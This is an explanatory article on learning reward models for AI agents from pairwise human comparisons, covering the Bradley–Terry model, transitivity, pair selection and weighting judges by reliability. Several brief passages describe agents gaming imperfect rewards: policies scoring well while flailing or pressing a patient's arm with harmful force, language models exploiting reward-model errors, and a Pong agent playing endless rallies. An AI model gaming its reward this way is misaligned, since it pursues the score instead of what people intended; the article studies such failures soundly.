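# Learning rewards for AI agents from a population's pairwise comparisons of their behaviour

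## What it means to learn a reward from comparisons of trajectories

Learning a reward from comparisons is a way to train an artificial agent when nobody can express its goal as a number. People watch pairs of recordings of the agent's behaviour and say which is better. A statistical model turns their answers into scores, and the agent then trains to behave in ways that score highly. Researchers call the method preference-based reinforcement learning or, most often when the agent is a language model, reinforcement learning from human feedback.

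An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. It may steer a robot, play a video game or operate a computer on someone's behalf. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, now usually a neural network. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of what the agent observed and did in one attempt at a task (people who build software agents also call this an "execution trace"), and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. In textbook reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called the reward at each step. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, though many systems shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step. Training changes the policy by trial and error to raise its expected return.

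In practice, somebody has to supply the reward that the textbook takes as given. Suppose a robot delivers parcels along a busy pavement, and we have three recordings of it. In F, it moves fast and passes close to people. In S, it moves slowly and keeps well clear of them. In M, its speed and distance are in between. The parcel arrives every time, so a reward for completed deliveries would be the same for all three, but most people who watched them would have an opinion about which was best.

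### Formulas, marks and comparisons

An engineer could write the opinion down as a formula that adds points for speed and subtracts points for each second spent within a metre of a pedestrian, but choosing the weights (how many points each is worth) is difficult. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on eight publications about self-driving cars that describe how the researchers arrived at their reward. In all eight cases, they adjusted it by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) observed 11 practitioners choosing weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must touch down between two flags and whose reward has eight weights. All of them could check their formula against an expert's choices between pairs of clips. Five had no further help and changed the weights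 about 50 times on average. Agents trained on their final formulas hit the landing pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a single number for how well their formula agreed with the expert. They changed the weights 44 times on average, and their agents hit the pad in 63% of attempts. With groups this small, the gap is very uncertain, but the task was hard for both groups.

Language models now write reward formulas too, usually better than people do, but the problem remains. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), 9 of 67 policies trained on such formulas earned more than 75% of the official reward on a set of simulated humanoid tasks, and the two raters, who were also authors of the paper, judged all nine unnatural. Some figures flailed when they should have been walking. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed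 on the arm with over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The official reward was also a formula, and a policy could score well on it without doing what people intended.

Giving each recording a mark out of five would avoid formulas altogether, but a judge (here, anyone who evaluates recordings) must then keep a fixed scale in mind. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, cite psychological evidence that the scale drifts during a session. Two judges may also use the same scale differently. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people evaluated computer-generated gestures using both marks and pairwise comparisons. The reliability coefficient between judges was 0.77 for pairs and 0.62 for marks, and a page of pairs took about six seconds less. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found much the same with 15 experts and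 150 Chinese paintings. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings reached 0.795 from comparisons and 0.697 from marks. The same experts judged the same pictures both ways, which makes the contrast unusually clean, although paintings are not trajectories.

A drawback of comparisons, which Zhao and colleagues also point out, is that they give an order in arbitrary units. S may beat F and M in every comparison and still be too dangerous for a public street. When rating paintings, Zhao and colleagues set the scale using the scores on which the experts agreed, and used comparisons to determine the order.

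### From recordings to a trained agent

The usual procedure is a loop, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled up to Atari games and simulated robots. First the agent acts under its current policy while the system records its trajectories. Judges may see whole trajectories or only segments, often a second or two of video.

The next step is to choose which pairs to ask about. A thousand recordings make 499,500 possible pairs, far more than anyone will judge, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) identifies collecting answers as the bottleneck of the whole method. Bewley and colleagues compare each new trajectory with a few earlier ones drawn at random. A more ambitious approach trains several reward models on the answers so far and asks about the pairs on which their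 predictions differ most, although Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks this did worse than random choice. This choice matters more when there are few answers, as in the user study of *CRED* (2026), a method for finding informative pairs of robot trajectories, where each participant answered only six questions per task.

The judge then says which recording is better. Many systems also accept "equally good" and "cannot compare". Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a win for each side and discarded the pairs marked "cannot compare". Discarding them is convenient but may lose the very pairs, such as F against S, in which two things that people care about conflict. Some comparisons need no judge. For *Robometer*, a reward model for robot arms, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) generated comparisons by rule from a collection of a million trajectories. The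 rules rank a successful demonstration above a failed attempt at the same task, and a video above a copy in which part of the action runs backwards. Such rules can teach a model what progress looks like, but not how close to a pedestrian is too close.

Bewley and colleagues describe the combined answers as a directed graph, with a point for every trajectory and an arrow for every answer. When many judges have compared the same pair, the arrows between the two points give a percentage, such as 73 of 100 judges preferring M to F. The database in the Atari and robotics work recorded the two segments and the answer, but not who gave it. Much of the later disagreement about the method stems from this omission.

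The next stage is to fit a reward model, a function with adjustable parameters that assigns a reward to each step, and hence a return to any trajectory, including ones that nobody has judged. The fitting procedure adjusts the parameters until the returns account for the judges' answers as well as possible. This requires a guess about which steps mattered, because a judge who prefers S to F does not say which second of the recording decided the choice. Bewley and colleagues make this guess explicitly. They first estimate one score per trajectory, then use a small decision tree to spread the scores over the steps, so that kinds of step that occur mostly in well-liked trajectories earn more. Most other systems use one neural network for both tasks.

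An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the agent, using the reward model's output in place of a reward from the environment. When the agent is a language model, engineers usually subtract from this reward a penalty for straying from the agent's earlier behaviour. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without the penalty, the agent may drift towards behaviour that the reward model scores wrongly and exploit the errors.

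The same danger is the reason to repeat the loop, since an improving agent does things that no judge has yet seen. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the judges' answers at the start of training, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless rallies.

### Scores for trajectories and ratings for agents

Pairwise comparisons can produce a score for each trajectory, which can be used to train an agent. They can also produce a rating, a single number for a whole agent, which a buyer or researcher can use to choose between agents. The two are easy to confuse because the arithmetic is nearly identical and the literature uses the same words for both.

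In *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) used 612 pairwise comparisons to rate and rank seven robot policies. For each comparison, an evaluator at one of seven universities set up a scene and a task, ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which, and stated a preference. Such a rating is useless as a reward because it doesn't show which of the policy's movements were good. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) needed both a reward model and ratings. They fitted the reward model to 1,130 comparisons of written plans for repairing damage done by a computer-operating agent, and used it to pick the best of several candidate plans. Then they had people compare the repair work of whole agents and computed ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. The agent with the reward model scored 120 points above the plain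 agent, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three.

A rating can disagree with an average of trajectory scores. An agent that does clearly better than its rival in 60% of attempts and crashes in the other 40% can win most comparisons but have a much lower average return.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Both products normally rest on one formula. Give each item a score s. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of a judge preferring A to B is

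P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. For trajectories, s is the return, the sum of the rewards the model assigns to the steps. Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable, by maximising the sum of log P(winner over loser) across all comparisons.

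Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the formula to a 1928 paper on chess by Zermelo. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Of the many derivations they collect, the one that shows most plainly what the model assumes starts by requiring odds to multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B 73% of the time, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. If B also beats C at 2.7 to 1, then A must beat C at 2.7 × 2.7, or about 7.3 to 1, which is 88%. The logarithms of the odds therefore add, in this case 1 + 1 = 2. This holds for every three items only if each item has its own number and the log-odds of one beating another equal the difference between their numbers, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

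Adding 5 to every score changes none of the formula's predictions, so we can learn only the differences between scores from the answers, as Liu and colleagues stress. A recording that never loses has no finite score, because a higher one would always fit the data a little better. Hamilton and colleagues show that all scores are finite exactly when, however the recordings are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. The formula also treats all comparisons as if they took place under the same conditions. Atreya and colleagues added terms for the difficulty of the task, because we learn little about either robot from a task that is trivial for both.

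### How consistent the answers must be

The Bradley–Terry model places strong constraints on the table of percentages. Various weaker constraints are known collectively as stochastic transitivity. Transitivity means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

Weak stochastic transitivity applies this to majorities. If at least half of the answers favour A over B, and at least half favour B over C, then at least half must favour A over C. The majority's preferences then rank the options, possibly with ties, so they cannot form a cycle such as F over M, M over S and S over F. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires the share favouring A over C to at least equal the larger of the other two shares. The review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) lists a moderate version, in which it must at least equal the smaller.

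| Assumption | A over C, if A beats B 73% and B beats C 73% | A over C, if A beats B 60% and B beats C 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | at least 50% | at least 50% |
| Moderate | at least 73% | at least 60% |
| Strong | at least 73% | at least 80% |
| Bradley–Terry | exactly 88% | exactly 86% |

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, analysed mathematically how much the stronger assumptions improve estimates of the whole table from a single noisy answer per pair. Under strong transitivity, the best possible error shrinks nearly as fast as under Bradley–Terry. Under weak or moderate transitivity, the worst case is almost as bad as with no assumption. Strong transitivity would therefore be enough in principle, but none of the computationally practical methods they examined attained the best rate across all strongly transitive tables,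 whereas Bradley–Terry is easy to fit.

They also show how reasonable people can satisfy the strong assumption and violate Bradley–Terry. Four cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres on a litre, and their comfort falls in the same order. Buyers always choose the more economical car if it leads by 10 kilometres or more. Otherwise they usually choose the more comfortable one. If car 1 beats car 2 in 6 cases of 8, and car 3 beats car 4 in 5 of 8, then on any single scale the gap between 1 and 2 is wider than the gap between 3 and 4. Adding the gap between 2 and 3 to both shows that 1 must beat 3 more often than 2 beats 4. But in this example 1 beats 3 in 7 cases of 8, while 2 beats 4 every time because it leads by 12 kilometres. A judge who rejects any robot that brushes against a pedestrian, and otherwise weighs speed against smoothness, would produce the same sort of pattern.

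Evidence for any of these assumptions is hard to get. Most statistical tests take transitivity as the null hypothesis and look for violations, but finding none may only mean that there were too few data, as Toyoda (2026) points out in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*. Toyoda's test takes intransitivity as the null hypothesis, so rejecting that hypothesis gives positive support for transitivity.

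Knowing the order of the trajectories is not enough to train an agent. An agent maximises expected return, and may have to choose between a policy that always produces M and one that produces F half the time and S the other half. Which policy is better depends on how far apart the scores of F, M and S are. Bradley–Terry estimates these gaps from how often judges disagree, giving a wide gap when they are nearly unanimous and no gap when they are evenly split.

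That inference also assumes that all judges share one scale, which is separate from everything in the table. If half the judges rank the robot's recordings F, M, S and the other half rank them S, M, F, every pair splits 50–50, as it would if everyone had tossed a coin. The log-odds are all zero, so they add perfectly, and Bradley–Terry gives the three recordings equal scores even though no judge is indifferent.

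Real judges can disagree widely. Li and colleagues had two people judge each of 130 pairs of repair plans and measured an agreement of 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute this to trade-offs on which people legitimately differ, but inattention or plans of nearly equal quality could produce the same figure.

### Five views of what the answers mean

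What should a designer conclude when judges split over F and S? There are five broad views.

1. All answers reflect one shared score, and the split is noise around a small difference between the recordings.
2. Some judges are more reliable than others, so there is still a right order and the better judges' answers should count for more.
3. People want different things and the score is a vote, whose outcome depends on who was asked and on the counting rule (in the standard method something close to the Borda score, an option's average share of wins).
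4. Comparisons should train the agent without a fixed score, by rewarding it for behaviour that wins against the alternatives, even if that means choosing among F, M and S at random.
5. Long agent sessions should be measured singly, not compared, because a person faced with two recordings of several hours each can check what happened in one of them more dependably than weigh it against the other.

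## The view that all answers reflect one shared score

Suppose that 60 of 100 judges prefer the slow delivery robot, S, to the fast one, F. On the simplest reading, S is slightly better than F and the other 40 judges made a mistake. Liu and colleagues explain that the standard method assumes the chance that S beats F is the same whoever answers. On this view, all judges consult the same underlying score and read it with some error.

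This view is plausible because people can disagree by mistake. People who compare hundreds of short videos work quickly, lose concentration and press the wrong key. Designers also often tell them what to look for, in which case they are measuring something rather than expressing a preference. Their answers can then differ even if there is one correct answer, just as five people timing the same race can get different times. Errors of this kind cancel out when many answers are combined. If each judge independently picks the better video 60% of the time, a majority of 101 judges will pick it about 98% of the time.

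A reward model pools the answers about similar recordings, so in practice nobody needs 101 answers about one pair. Fitting a separate score for each judge would lose much of this advantage, because 5,500 comparisons spread over 20 judges leave only 275 for each. A robot on a public pavement also can't drive differently for every passer-by, so somebody has to reduce the answers to one standard anyway.

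But errors cancel only if they are independent and don't systematically favour the worse recording. If a pedestrian in the video of F is hard to see, most judges will miss the danger, and adding more judges won't correct the error. The 40 who chose F may also have made no error, because they want their parcels sooner. The fitting procedure can't distinguish these cases from carelessness, since its only input is which recording won.

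### Fitting the score

The Bradley–Terry fit described earlier uses maximum likelihood, which means it makes the recorded answers as probable as possible. For each comparison, the program adds up the predicted rewards over each segment and subtracts the loser's total from the winner's. The logistic function turns this difference into p, the predicted probability of the recorded answer. The loss for the comparison is the cross-entropy loss, −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to one and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The *Preference Comparisons* module in the open-source imitation library still follows these steps, which come from the 2017 work on Atari games and simulated robots.

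For example, suppose the reward is *a* points for each metre travelled plus *b* points for each step spent within a metre of a pedestrian. At the start *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so only speed counts. The segment of F covers 3 metres and has two steps close to a pedestrian, while the segment of S covers 1 metre and has none. Their returns are 3 and 1, which gives S a 12% chance of being chosen, but the judge chooses S.

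To reduce the loss, the program adds 0.1 × (1 − p) × (winner's total − loser's total) to each weight, where 0.1 is the step size used here and the totals are for that weight's feature. The change is 0.1 × 0.88 × (1 − 3) ≈ −0.18 for metres travelled and 0.1 × 0.88 × (0 − 2) ≈ −0.18 for steps near a pedestrian.

| | Before the answer | After one update |
|---|---|---|
| Points per metre travelled (a) | 1.00 | 0.82 |
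| Points per step near a pedestrian (b) | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Return of F | 3.00 | 2.12 |
| Return of S | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Probability that S beats F | 12% | 21% |
| Loss when S wins | 2.13 | 1.54 |

The factor 1 − p makes surprising answers count for more. If the judge had chosen F, as the weights predicted, each weight would have moved by only 0.02. The update also penalised speed and closeness equally, because we can't tell from the answer which of them the judge disliked. A later comparison of two recordings in which the agent moves equally fast, but passes close to somebody in only one, would change b but not a. Learning a reward therefore takes many comparisons between recordings that differ in different ways.

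Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as it is here, the procedure is a logistic regression on the differences between the two segments' features. The same principle applies with a neural network, where training on an answer pushes the predicted reward up at every step of the winning segment and down, equally hard, at every step of the losing one. This all assumes that judges respond to accumulated reward rather than, for example, to regret, which is how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best ones available.

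If the shared-score assumption is true, more answers bring the estimate closer to the true score. In the classical theory that Liu and colleagues review, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. The precision also depends on how evenly the comparisons connect the items. If the assumption is false, more answers still make the estimate more precise, but the estimated score may be a compromise that no judge holds.

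### The experiments of 2017

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. They used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and in the games they blacked out the part of the screen that shows the score. They could then use the true reward to measure how well an agent had learned from comparisons alone.

For most tasks the judges were paid contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds to answer. The robot tasks used about 700 human comparisons each and the Atari games about 5,500, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of work per task. Contractors had to play each game for five minutes before judging it. They were told to choose the clip in which better things happened and to ignore how the agent got into its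 situation. For instance, if a clip began after the agent had died, they were to treat it as average play.

Each task also had its own guide. In the guide for Hopper, a one-legged robot, movement to the right mattered most, and height mattered only if the two clips were roughly tied. The car buyers in the previous section used the same kind of rule when they considered comfort only if fuel economy was close. No single score can reproduce such a rule exactly, but the agents still learned to hop, so a modest violation of the Bradley–Terry model need not do much harm.

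Christiano and colleagues made two changes to the basic fitting procedure that affect how it treats disagreement. First, they allowed for carelessness. They reasoned that people slip at a constant rate, however obvious the right answer is, so they assumed that the judge answers at random in 10% of cases, which replaces p with 0.05 + 0.9p. Under the plain formula, a single slip on a pair whose returns differ by 10 produces a loss of 10 and pushes the rewards with nearly full force. With the allowance, the loss can't exceed 3, and the push from that slip falls to less than a thousandth of its former strength. In the delivery example, the factor multiplying the update drops from 0.88 to 0.60.

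The allowance treats a very surprising answer as the judge's mistake rather than an error in the reward model. This is sensible when judges press the wrong key. But when a careful judge spots a near miss in an otherwise excellent recording, the answer looks the same in the data, and the formula discounts it too.

The second change was to train an ensemble of three reward models instead of one. Each model learned from its own random resample of the comparisons, and the agent's reward was the average of their rescaled outputs. The ensemble also helped choose the next pairs to compare.

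To measure the effect of human error, the researchers repeated the training with simulated answers from a program that always picks the segment with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, agents trained on 700 simulated answers performed nearly as well as an agent trained on the true reward. With 1,400, they performed slightly better than that agent, perhaps because the learned reward also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward later. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where human answers were clearly better, apparently because people were told to favour an upright posture, which turned out to be a useful hint.

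The Atari results were more mixed. With 3,300 simulated answers, the agents matched or came near ordinary reinforcement learning on Pong and BeamRider, but they never caught up on Breakout and Space Invaders. Human answers did about as well as the same number of simulated answers or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the weaker human results, but did not measure them separately: mistakes, inconsistency between different contractors judging the same run, and the uneven pace at which answers arrived. Because the database held no names, nobody could use it to check whether the contractors wanted different things or whether some were better judges.

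On Qbert, a game in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes, the agent trained on human answers never got past the first level. The researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to evaluate. On Enduro, a racing game, training on human answers worked better than training on the game's own score. An agent that drives at random almost never overtakes another car and so scores almost nothing, but the contractors gave credit for getting closer to one.

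To test the method on goals with no existing reward, the researchers taught the Hopper robot to do backflips by judging about 900 pairs themselves, which took under an hour. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

These results fit the view that disagreement is noise. If it is, the agent should need more answers, perhaps twice as many, but still learn the same thing, and that is roughly what happened on the robot tasks. But the instructions already defined good behaviour, so contractors had little to disagree about except the facts. The human evidence is also thin. Each result with human answers came from a single training run, while those with the simulated judge were averaged over three or five runs, and one of the authors supplied the answers for two of the robot tasks.

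#### Marks, clips and the Pong failure

Christiano and colleagues say they used comparisons because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent marks, especially on the robot tasks. They also tested how the choice affects learning by training a version of the reward model to predict each segment's exact total reward, as reported by a simulated judge. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari, neither version was consistently better. The test shows that comparisons can be easier to learn from even when the marks contain no human error.

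Each comparison of longer clips was more useful for training the reward model than one of shorter clips, but less useful per frame. With very short clips, judges spent most of their time working out what was happening, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

The Pong agent that played endless rallies had learned from comparisons gathered only at the start of training, when it still played badly. From clips of such play, the reward model could learn only part of what matters in the game, and the agent kept maximising that part. Gathering comparisons throughout training prevented this failure. The simulated judge in this experiment never made a mistake, so noise did not cause the failure and better judges would not have prevented it.

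### How much noise costs

Four years later, *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested noise directly. Its judges were all programs that used the same true reward, so the shared-score view was correct by construction. One program always answered correctly, and each of the others differed from it in one way. One flipped 10% of its answers, one answered at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, one gave more weight to the end of a segment, one declared ties between segments with similar returns, and one skipped pairs in which neither segment was good.

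Two training algorithms, one of them an updated version of the 2017 method, did fairly well with correct answers but often did poorly with the two judges that could be wrong. The second of those judges made exactly the kind of errors that the fitting formula assumes. These errors would have cancelled out with enough answers, but the budget was limited. When the task was to teach a four-legged robot to walk, the judges that declared ties or skipped poor pairs led to better results than the judge that always gave the correct answer. Pushing people to choose between two equally bad clips may therefore be a mistake, even when they can choose correctly.

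### Choosing which pairs to show

If answers are scarce, it makes sense to ask about the pairs that will provide the most information. Liu and colleagues give a formula for this information when the reward is a weighted sum of features. For a single weight, one answer provides p(1 − p) times the square of the difference between the two recordings on that feature, where p is the probability that one recording is preferred. The first factor is 0.25 when the outcome is a toss-up, 0.10 when one side has an 88% chance and 0.05 when it has a 95% chance. The second factor is just as important. If two recordings are almost identical, the outcome is a toss-up, but the answer provides almost no information because the difference between them is close to zero.

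For neural networks, the common substitute is ensemble disagreement, which means asking about the pairs on which several reward models differ most. Christiano and colleagues used three models and chose from ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed. Suppose the models give the first clip in one pair a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being preferred, while for another pair all three say 50%. Both averages are 50%, but an answer would show that one of the models is wrong only in the first case. A rule based only on the average, such as choosing the pairs with the highest entropy (a measure of how uncertain an outcome is), can't distinguish the two pairs.

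A more refined rule, information gain, takes the entropy of the average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions. Suppose two models give chances of 35% and 65% for one pair, and 70% and 100% for another. The spread is 30 points both times, so ensemble disagreement ranks the pairs equally. The information gain is about 0.07 bits for the first pair and 0.17 for the second, because one model gives an outcome of the second pair a 100% chance and the opposite answer would rule that model out.

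Christiano and colleagues found that choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement did worse than random choice on some tasks. They called the method a crude approximation and thought it would be ideal to estimate how useful each answer would be. One plausible reason for the failures, which they did not test, is that the ensemble's three models disagree most about highly unusual clips, which may have little to do with anything a trained agent will do. Disagreement did better in later work with simulated judges. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) adopted it because, of the selection rules in B-Pref, it had most reliably produced the best agents. But when Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) chose pairs by entropy in *LEMUR*, using several simulated judges with conflicting aims, they saw only a modest gain over random pairs.

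#### How many comparisons are enough

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) shows in simulation that choosing pairs carefully can save many comparisons. The study gave 100 imaginary items hidden true values, simulated the answers (including ties) and measured how well each method recovered the values. The best method borrows from the Swiss system of chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. After each round, it updates the ratings and pairs items for which p(1 − p) is high. It stopped, on average, after fewer than 2,500 comparisons, while the Bradley–Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better, and a full round robin, scored by counting wins, needed more than 15,000.

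The Swiss method may help less in practice. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos describe a Bradley–Terry fit that starts from zero and takes only 20 small steps. In their low-budget test, with about 11 comparisons per item, this fit probably stops well short of maximum likelihood and makes the baseline look worse than it should. Their items also have no features in common, so p(1 − p) is a better guide there than it would be for clips that may be nearly identical. The Swiss method must also wait for one round's results before choosing the next round's pairs, whereas random pairs can all be sent out at once. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos present the method as a way to collect better data, not as a replacement for a reward model that must assign a reward to every step.

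Making each answer less noisy also reduces the number of answers needed. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much weight a user gives to each of five aims, such as speed and safety, when a robot searches a house for an object. The user compares two groups of trajectories instead of two single trajectories. All the trajectories in a group are produced with the same weights, so accidents of a single attempt matter less. The three options below each involve watching 100 trajectories, and the last column gives the similarity between the inferred weights and those chosen by experts, where 1 is a perfect match.

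| Trajectories on each side | Comparisons | Similarity to experts' weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.86 |

With single trajectories, it took 500 comparisons to reach 0.90. Human evaluators' judgments showed a smaller difference in the same direction. They preferred the trajectory meant for a given scenario over one meant for another scenario 65% of the time when the weights came from pairs of trajectories, compared with 55% when they came from single trajectories.

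The number of comparisons needed also depends on how complicated the reward is. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) used a simulated human and robot to count the comparisons needed before the reward model mispredicted only 10% of preferences. Random pairs took 958, pairs chosen for information gain took 563, and a new rule that looks ahead took 413. At two minutes per comparison, the new rule would save a person about 18 hours compared with random pairs. But as the number of dimensions in the problem grew, choosing pairs for information gain lost its advantage over random choice, and at the highest number tested it needed more comparisons.

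### Active selection with real judges

Almost all of the evidence for active pair selection, in which the reward model is used to choose the pairs, comes from simulated judges. Simulated judges are so common that the imitation library has no other kind built in. The library picks pairs at random unless the user supplies another rule.

Results on active selection conflict for language models. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a selection rule with a mathematical guarantee on the number of comparisons it needs, and found that the rule consistently produced more accurate reward models than earlier methods. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection, which made each round of training take about 20 times as long. The one clear exception was a small model that sometimes lost much of its general ability when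 trained on random pairs, but not when trained on actively selected ones.

The judges in Oh and colleagues' study were AI models. The selection rule first chose the prompts for which the language model's responses were most uncertain, then took the pairs with the largest predicted gap in reward. By the formula above, answers on these pairs carry little information because the reward already predicts them with confidence. The study is therefore weak evidence against rules that select uncertain pairs.

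*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) is the most direct test on agent behaviour. It compares five ways of tracking a neural reward model's uncertainty, one of them new. Across 12 simulated tasks, such as walking, steering through a maze and twirling a pen, each method could request 60 comparisons from a pool of 150,000, after a warm-up of eight. A simulated judge answered, getting roughly 5% to 15% of the comparisons wrong. The table shows how much better choosing pairs by information gain did than choosing them at random, measured by how quickly and how far predictions for unseen pairs improved over the 60 answers.

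| How the method represents uncertainty | Gain over random pairs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a bell curve around the best fit) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| The new method (a running estimate of a few combined weights) | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

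Three of the five methods clearly benefited from choosing pairs by information gain instead of at random. The new method predicted very well, but it predicted almost as well with random pairs. When Zhou and Biyik chose pairs by ensemble disagreement or entropy, neither of the two best methods did better than it had with random pairs.

They then replaced the simulated judge with answers that crowd workers had given for an earlier project. None of the five methods predicted these answers well, and none did better with active selection than with random pairs. They attribute this to differing preferences within the crowd, since their method fits one set of rewards to everybody.

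This would explain the failure of active selection as well as the poor predictions. A reward model can be uncertain about a pair because it was trained on too few similar comparisons or because the judges disagree. Another answer helps when there are too few comparisons, but when the judges disagree, the answer depends mostly on who is asked. A rule that selects contested pairs may then keep using up its comparisons on them.

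Carelessness could also have produced the poor predictions, since Zhou and Biyik did not measure how often a worker would repeat an answer. It explains the failure of active selection less well. In the simulations in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, every rule needed more comparisons when answers were noisier, but the advantage of active selection grew. Those simulations used a different task and their own kind of noise, so this evidence is only suggestive. Showing the same pairs twice to the same workers would be a better test. If workers contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, that would support the shared-score view. If they repeat their own answers but still disagree with each other, random error cannot be the whole explanation.

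## The view that some judges are more reliable than others

Some people judge better than others. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) cites an earlier study of human feedback in which error rates ranged from 12% to 37%. The standard fit nevertheless gives everyone's answers the same weight. The 2017 experiments allowed for carelessness, but they assumed that everyone answers at random equally often.

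On this second view, there is still one correct order, but we can use a judge's record to decide how far to trust their next answer. The view is most natural when the question has a factual answer, such as which of two robot arms put a cup down closer to a mark. A few people may then be responsible for most of the mistakes, and giving their answers less weight should improve the scores. To do this, the designer has to record who gave each answer.

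### What weighting can gain

Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carla compare the same pairs of recordings and make their mistakes independently. Anna is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carla are each right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right if all three are right (32.4% of the time), if Anna and exactly one of the others are right (43.2%), or if Ben and Carla are right and Anna is wrong (3.6%). The majority vote is therefore right 79.2% of the time, which is worse than Anna's answer alone.

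A better rule weights each vote by the log-odds of the judge's accuracy, log(p / (1 − p)). Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, show that such weights give the most probable answer when errors are independent. Anna's weight is log 9, or about 2.2, and Ben and Carla each have a weight of log 1.5, or about 0.4. Ben and Carla together can't outvote Anna, so the weighted answer is always hers and is right 90% of the time. Six judges like Ben would all have to disagree with Anna to overrule her.

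Ben's and Carla's answers still affect how confident we should be. Anna's answer is right about 95% of the time when both agree with her, and 80% of the time when both disagree. The same formula gives a weight of zero to a judge who is right half the time, and a weight of −2.2 to a judge who is right only 10% of the time. The negative weight reverses that judge's answers, which are then as reliable as Anna's.

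### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

This calculation used accuracies that nobody knows in practice. Crowdsourcing platforms often estimate them by testing workers on questions with known answers, but a designer who had a correct answer for every pair of trajectories would not need judges. The designer can instead get much of the same information from how much the judges agree with each other.

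If two judges make independent errors and each is equally accurate whichever answer is correct, the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals (2p − 1)(2q − 1), where p and q are their accuracies. Anna agrees with Ben 58% of the time and with Carla 58% of the time, so the difference is 0.16 in both cases. Ben and Carla agree 52% of the time, so their difference is 0.04. Multiplying Anna's two differences and dividing by the third gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which is the square of 2p − 1 for Anna. So 2p − 1 is 0.8 and Anna's accuracy is 90%, calculated without knowing any of the correct answers.

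The square root could also be −0.8, which would mean accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40%. These would produce exactly the same pattern of agreement, but every answer taken to be right would be wrong. Parisi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that most judges do better than chance.

The estimates also need a lot of data. With 100 shared pairs, chance moves each agreement figure by about 0.1, which is more than twice Ben and Carla's 0.04. Larger crowds help because they let us check each judge against many others. Parisi and colleagues do this using the main pattern (the leading eigenvector) in the table of covariances between judges. Each judge's entry in this eigenvector is proportional to 2p − 1. In their simulations, 100 artificial judges with accuracies between 30% and 80% answered 600 questions. The most accurate judge received the largest weight at least 80% of the time and one of the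 five largest weights more than 99% of the time.

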